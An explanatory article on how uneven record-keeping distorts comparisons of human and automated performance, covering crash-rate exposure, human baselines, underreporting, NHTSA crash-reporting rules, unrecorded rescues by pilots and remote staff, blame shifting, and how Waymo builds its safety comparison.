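# Selective documentation in comparisons of human and AI performance used to justify automation

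## What a comparison between AI and human failures measures

Selective documentation, in comparisons of people with artificial intelligence (AI), means recording the failures or successes of one side more completely than those of the other, whether or not this is deliberate. It matters because a company or public body that wants to automate a task will often cite a figure for how much less the machine fails than people do, and that figure depends on two separate sets of records. For example, Waymo states that its driverless taxis, which had covered 271.3 million miles in five US areas by the end of June 2026, had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

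The percentage comes from a ratio of two rates, each a number of failures divided by an amount of activity. Waymo says the comparison "boils down to 4 simple counts", which are the crashes and miles for its own vehicles and the crashes and miles for human drivers. The published percentages imply roughly 3 serious crashes for Waymo, against about 58 expected at the human rate over the same mileage. Before counting anything, someone has to decide what counts as a failure and which humans to include. The mileage figures also need some care.

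A count of failures means little without exposure, the amount of activity in which a failure could have occurred, such as miles driven or patients seen. A fleet that drives ten times as far as another will probably have more crashes even if it drives better. The main US source of crash reports for automated vehicles does not require exposure data. Under the Standing General Order (SGO) of 2021, since amended, the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA makes companies report crashes involving two kinds of technology: automated driving systems (ADS), which do all the driving at least within set conditions, and driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human must supervise. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the companies do not have to state how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Anyone who wants a crash rate must get the mileage from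 the operator, and few operators publish it.

Even when the mileage is known for both human drivers and an AI fleet, their crash rates are comparable only if they count the same unit. Waymo gives national figures for 2022 of about 5.9 million police-reported crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first inflates the fleet's relative crash rate by about three-quarters.

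The outcome definition determines which events count as failures, so changing it can change the result even when the driving is the same. Over the same miles, Waymo's 95% reduction becomes 82% when a failure is defined as a crash with any reported injury. Neither figure is wrong, because they measure different outcomes, but a reader who sees only one cannot tell what the other would be.

A comparison also depends on its human baseline, the human performance figure with which someone compares the AI system. Waymo's baseline covers all human drivers in its areas, including drunk and distracted ones, because the company wants to measure how its vehicles change the status quo. For other research, it has modelled a driver who is unimpaired and watching the hazard. It has no crash rate for such a driver because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. A careful driver deciding whether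 to take a robotaxi might still find a comparison with the modelled driver more relevant.

An older case shows how much the choice of human baseline can change a comparison. Cruise, a former robotaxi operator, compared its first million driverless miles with human ride-hail driving in San Francisco. The researchers behind that baseline put the human rate at one crash per 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million miles, some twenty times the national police-reported figure. Different drivers and streets account for part of the gap, and different rules for detecting crashes presumably account for much of the rest. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises the estimate for relying on some non-conservative assumptions, which matters because a high human crash rate makes driverless cars look safer by comparison.

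### The formula for uneven capture

Suppose now that the exposures are right, the outcome definition is the same on both sides and everyone accepts the human baseline. The comparison can still mislead, because neither record holds every failure. The capture rate is the share of real failures of a given kind that enter the record. The recorded failure rate on each side is the true rate multiplied by that side's capture rate, and dividing the AI's recorded rate by the human one gives:

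observed ratio = true ratio × (AI capture rate ÷ human capture rate)

A ratio below 1 means the AI fails less often than humans. For example, if humans actually fail 10 times per million tasks and the AI fails 8 times, the true ratio is 0.8.

| | Human failures per million tasks | AI failures per million tasks | The AI appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10 | 8 | 20% better |
| Record with 50% human capture and 100% AI capture | 5 | 8 | 60% worse |
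| Record with 50% human capture and 30% AI capture | 5 | 2.4 | 52% better |

In this example, the same machine doing the same work appears much worse or much better than people depending on what was recorded. The arithmetic is correct and every recorded event happened.

So only the ratio of the capture rates matters. If both sides record half of their failures, or both record a tenth, the 20% stays the same, though smaller counts make it less certain. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* shows the same pattern in simulated data. When tests missed infections equally often among vaccinated and unvaccinated people and gave no false positives, the estimated effect was off by 1 to 3%. When tests caught 97.5% of infections among the vaccinated but 92.5% among the unvaccinated, the estimated odds ratio (similar to the ratio used here)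 was 9% too high, which made the vaccine look weaker than it was. When the two rates were swapped, the estimate was 4% too low.

The formula assumes that every entry in the record is a real failure. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) covers the general case, in which a record can also contain false entries. Its "sensitivity" is the capture rate, and its result reduces to the plain formula when there are no false entries. When there are some, the exact correction requires more information than is usually available, but a useful limit still holds. If the AI looks better but is actually no better, then either the AI-to-human ratio of capture rates or the AI-to-human ratio of false-entry rates must be at least as low as the observed ratio.

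This gives a quick test for any published claim. For uneven recording alone to produce a 95% reduction, the share of AI failures recorded would have to be a twentieth of the share of human failures recorded, or the human records would have to contain false entries at twenty times the AI's rate. Gaps that large are implausible for crashes that cause serious injuries. A claimed 20% reduction is much less secure, because recording 72% of AI failures and 90% of human failures would produce it even if the true failure rates were equal. The test covers only recording, and a badly chosen baseline or a mismatch in exposure can also distort the comparison.

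Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, applies the same reasoning to types of crash. Jang used a language model to sort companies' crash narratives by type and found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was only 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. If the model never put other crashes in that class, it would have had to miss more than half of the real ones to produce this gap.

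Using the formula to correct a comparison, rather than test one, requires actual capture rates, which are poorly known for people. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* provides one measured figure. The US health department's inspector general checked hospitals' reporting systems for harm events that its own reviewers had found among hospitalised Medicare patients, and half were missing.

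Estimates of how many road crashes go unreported vary widely. NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2015), with interviews completed in 2010, found 0.45 unreported crashes for each one reported to police. It cites an earlier study of 100 cars fitted with recording equipment that found 4.5. These figures imply that police records capture about 69% and 18% of crashes, respectively. Analysts often apply an underreporting adjustment, which raises a recorded rate to account for unreported events. Based on these figures, the multiplier could be anywhere from 1.45 to 5.5. Estimates for injury crashes differ less. The telephone survey put the unreported share at 15%, while the later NHTSA estimate that Waymo uses is 32%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for its serious-injury figure, so any serious human crash missing from police files makes human drivers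 look better than they are.

### Where records become uneven

The comparison can be uneven in which failures people count, who or what they attribute each failure to, and whether they record failures that somebody prevented.

The most obvious of these is how failures are counted. Hospital staff told the inspector general's reviewers that they had not considered many of the missing events to be harm, or that it was not standard practice to capture them. If a hospital brought in dosing software that logged each of its own errors automatically, while nurses went on reporting theirs by hand, the software would look worse than the nurses even if it were somewhat better. In some settings, one side's outcomes never occur. For example, a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail cannot miss a court date. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

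Attributing a failure to the humans instead of the AI changes both counts, lowering one and raising the other. In the invented case, with equal exposure, assigning 2 of the AI's 8 failures to the humans changes the counts from 8 and 10 to 6 and 12, and the AI's advantage grows from 20% to 50%. This problem arises constantly with driver assistance, since the system may hand control back just before the impact. NHTSA's order addresses it with a fixed window, requiring the company to report any sufficiently severe crash if the system was running within 30 seconds of it. With a one-second window, some of the same crashes would count as the driver's.

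The wording of crash narratives can also shift the blame. In the federal data, the coded contact areas showed that the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes. Jang's language model, using the operators' narratives, identified the automated vehicle as the striking one in only 7 of those, although it was instructed to use only the geometry of the contact. Using the narratives cut the automated vehicles' apparent share of striking roles from 10.7% to 4.1%, so Jang based the main analysis of striking roles on the coded fields.

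Prevented failures are a harder case, and the formula does not cover them. When a supervising driver grabs the wheel in time, or a pharmacist catches a wrong dose, no crash or injury occurs. The record is complete by its own outcome definition, but its failure rate measures the combined performance of the machine and the person who intervened. If the plan is to remove that person, the rate makes the machine look safer than it would be alone. Accident records also leave out how often people prevent accidents, including in situations that other people or machines created.

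### Why the gaps arise

Most of this uneven documentation can arise without bad faith, and some of it comes from the law. NHTSA's order binds the manufacturers, developers and operators it names, but not individual motorists. Property damage above a threshold is enough to make a crash involving an automated driving system (ADS) reportable, while a driver-assistance crash must involve a death, an airbag deployment, a trip to hospital, or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. A comparison of all the ADS reports with police files will tend to favour the human drivers, because only the ADS companies had to report so much.

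Sensors matter at least as much. A robotaxi has sensors that detect minor contacts and send the data to its operator. A privately owned car with driver assistance may send nothing useful, in which case the manufacturer learns of a crash only if the owner reports it. NHTSA warns that a company with advanced telemetry may report more crashes than a rival because it knows about more of them. Better records can therefore make a company look more dangerous than its rivals.

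The telephone survey gives little support to the common explanation that drivers keep quiet about crashes to protect their insurance premiums. Of the people who had not reported a crash to police, 53% said the damage to the vehicle was not serious enough and 0.7% mentioned the cost of insurance. People may not admit to such motives on the telephone. The survey's discussion of its limits raises this possibility, noting that few respondents admitted to driving without a licence or insurance. But drivers reported 56% of these crashes to their insurers, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to protect their premiums.

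Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold some crash details as commercial secrets, including the software version, whether the vehicle was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative of the crash. Consumer Reports, in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, accepts that some technical details deserve protection but objects to redacting accounts of what happened on a public road. Withholding the narrative does not change the number of crashes, but it stops outsiders from checking who did what. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, see a wider tension because the operator often has both the best data and a stake in the result. They do not think this makes operators' own studies invalid, and they propose an "evaluation contract" that would openly state the assumptions behind a comparison.

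A gap in a record is a choice when the record keeper knows about it, could close it and doesn't. Ford's missing data on two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, its driver assistance system, comes close to meeting this definition. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that these programs did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment. According to Consumer Reports, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators called.

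A company has to report a crash only once it receives notice of it, so a manufacturer that collects less data has less to report. Leaving airbag signals out of a data feed can have this effect even if the manufacturer doesn't intend to hide crashes. Consumer Reports has asked NHTSA to require any manufacturer technically able to receive such data or monitor its vehicles to identify and report crashes.

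## Accident causes and rescues that go unrecorded

Even a complete count of crashes does not show their causes. Investigators determine those by working backwards from the harm, and they usually find that a person did something wrong shortly before it. Advocates of automation have concluded that if people cause nearly all accidents, replacing them should prevent nearly all accidents. The best-known figure in this argument is that human error causes 94% of US car crashes.

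### The 94% figure

The 94% figure comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), a short summary of a 2005–2007 survey. Researchers went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes involving light vehicles, representing about 2.2 million crashes nationally. For each crash they normally named one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact, which is often the last failure in a longer chain. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%. They could not determine it in the remaining 2%.

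The survey normally assigned each crash only one critical reason, so the 94% figure hardly reflects shared causes. If a driver with worn tyres takes a badly signed bend too fast, the critical reason is assigned to the driver, because speeding was the last failure. The survey recorded contributing factors separately, but they do not affect the 94%. It also caught only a small share of vehicle faults, because the researchers mostly looked at the outside of the vehicles and did not inspect them in detail. NHTSA acknowledged this weakness and warned that the critical reason was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as a finding of fault.

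Officials who repeated the number dropped the warning. According to an Associated Press story carried by Sentinel Colorado, state agencies and the US Transportation Department restated it as a finding that 94% of serious crashes happened "due to human error", often while promoting automated vehicles. NHTSA's own website used that wording in a section on the safety potential of such vehicles. A Maine resident also attached the summary to testimony against vehicle safety inspections and cited the 2% for mechanical failure, which is probably the number the survey was least able to measure.

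In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told the Associated Press that the figure was inaccurate and "dangerous", because it relieved everyone except road users of responsibility for safety. NHTSA removed it from its materials within days. In Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), Homendy said automated-vehicle companies had used the number to claim their cars would simply fix the problem. Homendy also accepted that drivers bear some of the responsibility. The industry still makes this argument, which doesn't depend on the number. In *Looking Under the Hood* (2025), Farrah testified to Congress for the industry's association about the benefits of "removing opportunities for human error".

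The 94% figure would be weak support for automation even if it measured causes correctly. It is a share of crashes and doesn't account for miles driven, so it would be the same whether people crashed once in a thousand miles or once in a million. It also doesn't measure how often a machine would fail on the same roads.

Automation would still eliminate some human errors, because software does not get drunk or fall asleep. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts* (2020) lists 10,265 deaths from alcohol-impaired driving in 2015, 29% of all road deaths that year. Sleep accounts for less. In its crash survey, NHTSA found a sleepy or sleeping driver in 3.2% of the cases with a driver-related critical reason. A car that keeps to the limit and slows for bends would also avoid many speeding crashes, though the survey's summary groups speeding with other bad decisions and gives no separate share for it.

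These savings could be large, though they fall well short of 94%. Some of the 10,265 people would have died even if the driver had been sober. The most common critical reasons were failures to notice something (41% of those assigned to drivers) and bad decisions, such as misjudging a gap (33%). An automated car also has to notice things and make decisions, so it can fail in both ways. Some of the savings do not require replacing the driver. For instance, the 2021 US infrastructure law directs carmakers to install technology to prevent drunk driving.

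Measured crash rates are better evidence for comparing human and automated driving than lists of crash causes. Waymo's human baseline includes impaired drivers, so its results already reflect the benefit of avoiding impaired driving, along with any new errors the software makes.

### Rescues by pilots

Lists of causes also leave out the accidents that people prevent, and most of the research on this comes from aviation. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), begins with a figure much like the 94%: human error plays a part in up to 80% of aviation accidents. The report describes how Uber, when planning flying taxis, noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want full autonomy "as quickly as possible". That conclusion assumes that pilots make flying less safe on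 balance. Accident records cannot show whether this is true, because they contain only the flights that went wrong.

The report compares this to a problem in the Second World War, when Allied planners wanted to put armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald advised protecting the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. In aviation safety, the missing cases are the successes. Millions of flights end normally for each accident that investigators study, and few airlines or regulators collect data on how the crews achieved this.

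A US working group on flight-deck automation gave an idea of how much is missing when it found that crews had to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of flights, in most cases without trouble. *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), from the US pilots' union ALPA, uses this finding to estimate the number of interventions per accident. Between 2007 and 2016 there were about 629,000 successful jet flights for each accident worldwide. If crews intervened on 20% of them, there were about 126,000 interventions per accident. If human error contributed to 80% of accidents, there were about 157,000 interventions per accident involving human error. Holbrook has also used a range of 70% to 80% for human error, and the lower end would raise the ratio to about 180,000.

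The union has an interest in keeping pilots in cockpits, and the calculation mixes data from different sources. More importantly, not every intervention prevents an accident. Many malfunctions are minor, and automation could handle some of the others. The ratio is still useful because it shows how few real rescues would reverse the argument. Suppose that removing pilots would prevent every accident that human error contributed to and cause no new kinds of accident. Flying would still become more dangerous if more than one in 157,000 of those interventions had prevented an accident that automation would not have. Nobody knows the true share, so the 80% figure cannot settle whether pilots should be removed.

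Holbrook and colleagues did not measure the 20% themselves. They interviewed airline pilots and control-tower staff, then looked in flight records for signs of the behaviour the interviewees described. In some flights, the crew reset the target speed or slowed the descent in time to avoid being too fast at 1,000 feet. Monitoring software could have flagged these flights if they had been too fast, but they look ordinary because the crew acted early. The interviewees said people in their jobs tended not to report such actions because they saw them as part of normal work. Flight records alone are not enough because they do not show why a crew acted.

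The report shows that this behaviour exists and that existing data can reveal it, but not how many accidents it prevents. It also cites a study of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% of flights fully followed the published height and path for their arrival. Some crews may have been avoiding storms, but the study could not determine the reasons. An automated system that followed the published procedure exactly would fly in a way that crews seldom do, with unknown consequences. In later work, a team from NASA and Embry-Riddle, an aviation university, analysed video from simulators for examples of good pilot performance, according to Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety*.

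Unrecorded rescues distort a comparison of overall accident rates much less than a comparison of accident causes. When a driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, the human crash rate per mile is lower, so the rate reflects the rescue even though nobody recorded it. The comparison is distorted when a person rescues a machine, because the prevented crash lowers the machine's rate.

### Rescues of the machine

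For over a decade, California had a partial record of such rescues. From 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated vehicles to report "disengagements", most of which occurred when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or safety concern. Journalists and others have sometimes used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. The DMV advises against this, saying in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

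A low disengagement rate can mean good software, easy streets or a safety driver who waits longer before taking over. If one company tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt and another tells them to wait, the first will report more disengagements even with identical software, and may also have fewer crashes. Lin and colleagues add that companies choose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies, and that earlier analyses found large differences in how they reported. Not every disengagement prevents a crash, since the car might have coped on its own, and identifying the ones that did requires working out what would have happened if the driver had done nothing.

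The reports also left out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and, above all, vehicles operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial robotaxi service. Companies tested for about 9 million miles in California in the year to November 2025. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles there between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It did not have to report disengagements for the miles it drove under its deployment permit.

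California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that end disengagement reports and require several other kinds of data:

| Event | What companies must report | Testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | Malfunctions that stop the system driving reliably, including those where a test driver takes over | Yes | Yes |
| Immobilisation | A driverless vehicle stuck in a traffic lane until someone retrieves it or drives it, on site or remotely | Yes | Yes |
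| Hard braking | A sharp loss of speed on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Yes | No |
| Crashes and mileage | Crashes in the federal format, and total miles | Yes | Yes |

This is a clear improvement for deployed fleets. The DMV used to learn of stranded robotaxis only from news reports and social media. In 2023 San Francisco's transport authority said the city probably knew of only a fraction of the stops, since most of the known ones happened late at night when few people were around to notice.

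But some rescues may now go unrecorded. The old definition covered a safety driver taking over to prevent a bad turn when nothing had malfunctioned, but the new one may not. If a robotaxi is stuck and a remote worker's advice gets it moving again, it does not count as immobilised, because nobody had to fetch it or drive it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces training and licensing standards for remote staff, but its list of new safety metrics does not include how often those staff help.

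The companies have not published how often remote staff assist their vehicles either. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them for this rate, and all seven declined to give it, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told the senator that such figures are not comparable between companies and could mislead. Waymo wrote that the raw number of requests was "not material" to understanding how its system performs, and in the same letter promoted the system as "eliminating human errors" such as distraction and fatigue.

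Waymo said that about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, which drive over 4 million miles a week. That is roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles, or one hour of agent time for every 340 miles. Waymo says that requests take "a matter of seconds". If each took 30 seconds and the agents were never idle, they could answer one request for every 3 miles driven. The real rate is presumably much lower, but it cannot be calculated from the staffing figures.

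Remote help probably prevents few crashes. Waymo says its remote agents advise the car but do not drive it, that the car usually resolves the question before they answer, and that the service is not meant for avoiding collisions. This is plausible, since an exchange lasting several seconds is too slow to prevent most crashes. Remote help is more likely to reduce the number of blocked roads and abandoned trips. Tesla's staff have more control, as they can drive a robotaxi remotely at up to 10 mph.

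Remote staff can also cause failures. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. The car acted on that information, although companies say their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. A record of traffic violations would count this human mistake against the robotaxi but would have no entry for correct advice that prevented a violation. Uneven recording of remote agents' work can therefore make the software look worse as well as better.

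Waymo logs every interaction with its agents and tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, so it could publish the missing request rate. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey was asking NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations. Waymo's crash figures are fair evidence about a service that includes 70 agents, but weaker evidence about the same software with far fewer agents per car. Other kinds of automation have the same problem, for instance when court staff override a mistaken risk score.

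### Who takes the blame

When a human operator fails to rescue an automated system, the operator may take the blame for the machine. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this happens regularly in automated systems. In Elish's analogy, an operator with limited control absorbs the blame when the whole system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, but this protects the technology's reputation rather than the people inside. In a comparison of failure rates, this moves failures from the machine's record to the human one.

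Elish's clearest example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected as designed, and the pilots responded wrongly to the stall that followed. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and was replacing them, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft. French investigators described a combination of causes, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback the aircraft gave them, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

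Elish traces this partly to how regulators certify autopilots. Under the standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can have failed by those standards. Anyone who later counts accident causes may well record the crash as human error, adding to the statistic that people use to argue for more automation.

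Similarly, within days of an Uber test car killing a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. But the car's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system drove. The safety driver may also have been looking at a phone, and so probably deserved some of the blame.

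Elish chose these cases to illustrate how blame can shift, so they do not show how often it does. Elish also gives a counterexample in which the press blamed the computer: the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Elish attributes this to the accidents becoming public only after months of investigation, and to the technicians having no way to know the machine had malfunctioned.

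Two recent cases also count against a strong version of the argument. In the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB pointed to overreliance on automation and gaps in federal oversight, although each car had a driver who could have taken all the blame. In 2023, a human hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. California revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before the dragging began. The company lost its business in the state even though a human had started the accident. But the robotaxi had no safety driver to blame, so this case fits Elish's account better than it first appears.

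The evidence suggests that blame shifts most easily to the operator in the first days after an accident, when an operator is nearby and little is known about the software. Careful investigation can sometimes correct this, but the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant found systemic problems and still emphasized human failures over equipment failures. This evidence does not show that automation is unsafe overall, and Elish notes that it has made flying much safer.

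The time window for reporting a crash also affects who is blamed for it. In October 2021, a rounding error shut down the automated driving system of a Pony.ai test car, which hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds. Both NHTSA's 30-second window and the five-second window Tesla uses for its own figures would include this crash.

Elish also suggests that other road users can take the blame. Google's early self-driving cars were hit from behind surprisingly often, and the drivers behind them were held responsible. Elish wondered whether the cars had braked or slowed unexpectedly. Later evidence gives this some support. According to the California State Assembly, 58% of automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. NHTSA investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking after several such crashes, and closed the case in 2024 after Cruise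 issued a software recall. In such a collision, police may well find the driver behind at fault, even if the robotaxi braked for no good reason. California's new braking reports should help identify these cases, since companies must say what kind of object triggered the braking. However, the requirement does not apply to robotaxis operating under a deployment permit.

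## Robotaxi crash reports against police records of human crashes

Waymo avoids disputes over blame by counting every crash its vehicles are involved in, whoever caused it, and comparing the total with human crashes counted the same way. The comparison still depends on which crashes get recorded. Waymo's crash data come from the reports it must send NHTSA under the Standing General Order (SGO), while the human data come from police files, and nobody designed the two systems to be used together.

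### What each system records

Under the SGO, a crash is any physical impact with another road user or with property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, describes a low threshold for reporting. A company has "notice" of a crash once it receives information from any source, such as vehicle data, a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, and it must report the crash even if it has not verified the claim. This applies even if its vehicle touched nothing, for example when someone alleges that a robotaxi's braking made two other cars collide.

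NHTSA's reporting requirement is this broad because the agency uses the reports as an early warning of defects and wants them while the evidence is fresh. The agency says the order is not designed to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and in May 2026 it declined to add mileage to the required data. As a result, the reports probably capture close to 100% of robotaxi crashes, along with some false entries, and both the high capture rate and the false entries make robotaxis look worse in comparisons with human drivers.

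A human crash enters police files only if someone calls the police or an officer comes across it, and an officer then writes a report. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), written for NHTSA, estimates how many crashes have no police report. Waymo takes its 32% figure from this study.

| Outcome in 2019 | Share not reported to police |
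|---|---|
| Crashes with property damage only | 59.7% |
| Crashes with a non-fatal injury | 31.9% |
| People with minor injuries | 33.9% |
| People with moderate injuries | 27.2% |
| People with serious injuries | 6.3% |
| People with severe, critical or fatal injuries | 0% |

The zero in the last row is closer to an assumption than a measurement, since Blincoe and colleagues believe police learn of virtually all such injuries. Their 32% for injury crashes is about twice the 15% from NHTSA's telephone survey, partly because they adjusted for minor injuries that the survey had missed.

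Police recorded about 10.2 million of the 22.9 million vehicles that crashed in 2019, or 45%. If a robotaxi fleet crashed exactly as often as people do and reported every crash, comparing its reports with police records would make its crash rate appear 2.2 times the human rate. The distortion may be greater, because operators have also reported contacts that few motorists would consider crashes. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of those Waymo has reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo says there is no reliable human figure to compare this with.

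Raw counts of SGO reports therefore exaggerate how often robotaxis crash compared with people. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counted only the crashes a person would typically report to police and found 68% fewer for Waymo than for human drivers.

Waymo's page gives two figures for the share of human drivers' property-damage crashes that go unreported, 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, and cites the same NHTSA study for both. The study's figure is 59.7%, so 69.7% is presumably a typo. Using it to correct for underreporting would mean multiplying the police count by 3.3 instead of 2.5. Waymo's headline results use neither figure, because they leave out crashes that only damaged property, unless an airbag went off.

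### The June 2025 amendment

NHTSA has amended the order three times, in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, changed what operators of automated driving systems have to report and when.

| | Before | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with only property damage | Any amount of damage | Damage likely to exceed $1,000, or no other vehicle involved, or the automated vehicle struck another vehicle or object |
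| Most severe crashes | Some within one day | Within five calendar days |
| Same crash known to several companies | Each company reports it | Usually one company reports it |
| Month without crashes | Report still required | No report |

The "most severe" group covers crashes that involve a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or any strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Reports on the remaining crashes are due by the 15th of the following month.

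The amendment changed little about confidentiality. Companies can still ask NHTSA to withhold the same three details, including the narrative, and the agency says this is consistent with its approach since 2021. The new form dropped the street address and postcode, although NHTSA restored the postcode that September. Waymo publishes the dates and locations of its own crashes, so outsiders can still match them to police records.

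The effect on comparisons over time is larger. Minor crashes and duplicates dropped out of the reports in June 2025, so a fall in the number of reports after that date is not evidence of safer driving. The new threshold also depends on which vehicle hit the other. An operator no longer has to report a crash in which a motorist bumps a stationary robotaxi and does $600 of damage, but it must still report one in which the robotaxi does the same damage to a stationary car. NHTSA chose this rule to filter out cases in which another driver ran into a stopped vehicle. As a result, the share of reports in which the robotaxi hit the other vehicle should rise even if its driving has not changed.

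No records of human crashes use a rule like this. Waymo (2025) therefore stopped using a human benchmark for its rate of crashes with any damage. It had already called that benchmark the least trustworthy one available. It said the amendment would not affect its other outcomes, because every crash with an injury would still have to be reported.

As NHTSA describes its reporting criteria, an injury alone makes a crash reportable only if it is fatal or sends someone to hospital. Suppose another car gently hits a robotaxi from behind, causing $800 of damage, and the passenger complains of a sore neck but goes home. Nothing in NHTSA's description requires a report. If Waymo did not report such crashes voluntarily, its recorded injury rate would fall without any improvement in safety.

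The effect is probably small. According to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, Waymo had 79% fewer airbag crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark after 96 million miles, which it reached around the time of the amendment. Both figures are now 82%. If many minor injuries had gone unreported since then, the injury figure should have risen more than the airbag figure, and it has not. This is a rough check because the mix of cities has also changed.

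### How Waymo builds its comparison

Waymo follows the RAVE checklist, a published set of recommendations for studies of this kind. Waymo's three main outcomes are any reported injury, an airbag deployment in any vehicle involved, and serious injury or death. It argues that these matter more for safety than minor damage, and that human crash records capture them better. In June 2025 it removed police-reported crashes from its main page because police records in California systematically miss property-damage crashes.

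Waymo counts injuries to anyone inside or outside its vehicle. In October 2024, after hearing from outsiders who had worked with the data, it began including crashes in which someone alleged an injury of unknown severity, which added four crashes to the total. Waymo also added a crash in which a rider fell off a minibike and the riderless bike tumbled into a Waymo's path. The impact with the Waymo hurt nobody, but a database of human crashes would have counted it.

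The definition of serious injury is less consistent between the two groups. A human crash qualifies if the police report rates someone's injury as incapacitating or fatal. A Waymo crash must also be listed as serious or fatal in Waymo's own SGO report, because Waymo requests the police report only for those crashes. If Waymo reports a moderate injury and the officer rates it as incapacitating, the crash isn't counted. Waymo also leaves out a case if the police report has not arrived by publication. Both rules can only lower Waymo's count, which is 3 against about 58 expected. Two missing cases would cut the reduction from 95% to 91%, so the rules could change the exact figure but are unlikely to change the conclusion.

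Next, Waymo excludes from its own data crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle and those in which its vehicle was in a legal parking space. Police data do not count such vehicles as crashed vehicles either, so the exclusions make the two datasets comparable in this respect. However, if a robotaxi stops suddenly and causes two other cars to collide without touching it, the comparison omits the robotaxi, as it would a human driver who did the same.

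Waymo bases its human benchmark on state records of police-reported crashes and of miles driven in the counties where it operates. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) describe how they matched vehicle types, road types and locations. The benchmark covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, to match Waymo's own count.

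A county average is still a poor match for a taxi service, which drives mostly where people want rides. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate by location, dividing each area into cells of about half a square mile. If people in a city crash 2 times per million miles in the quiet half and 6 times in the busy half, and drive equally in both, the average is 4. A fleet that drives three-quarters of its miles in the busy half should be compared with a benchmark of 5.

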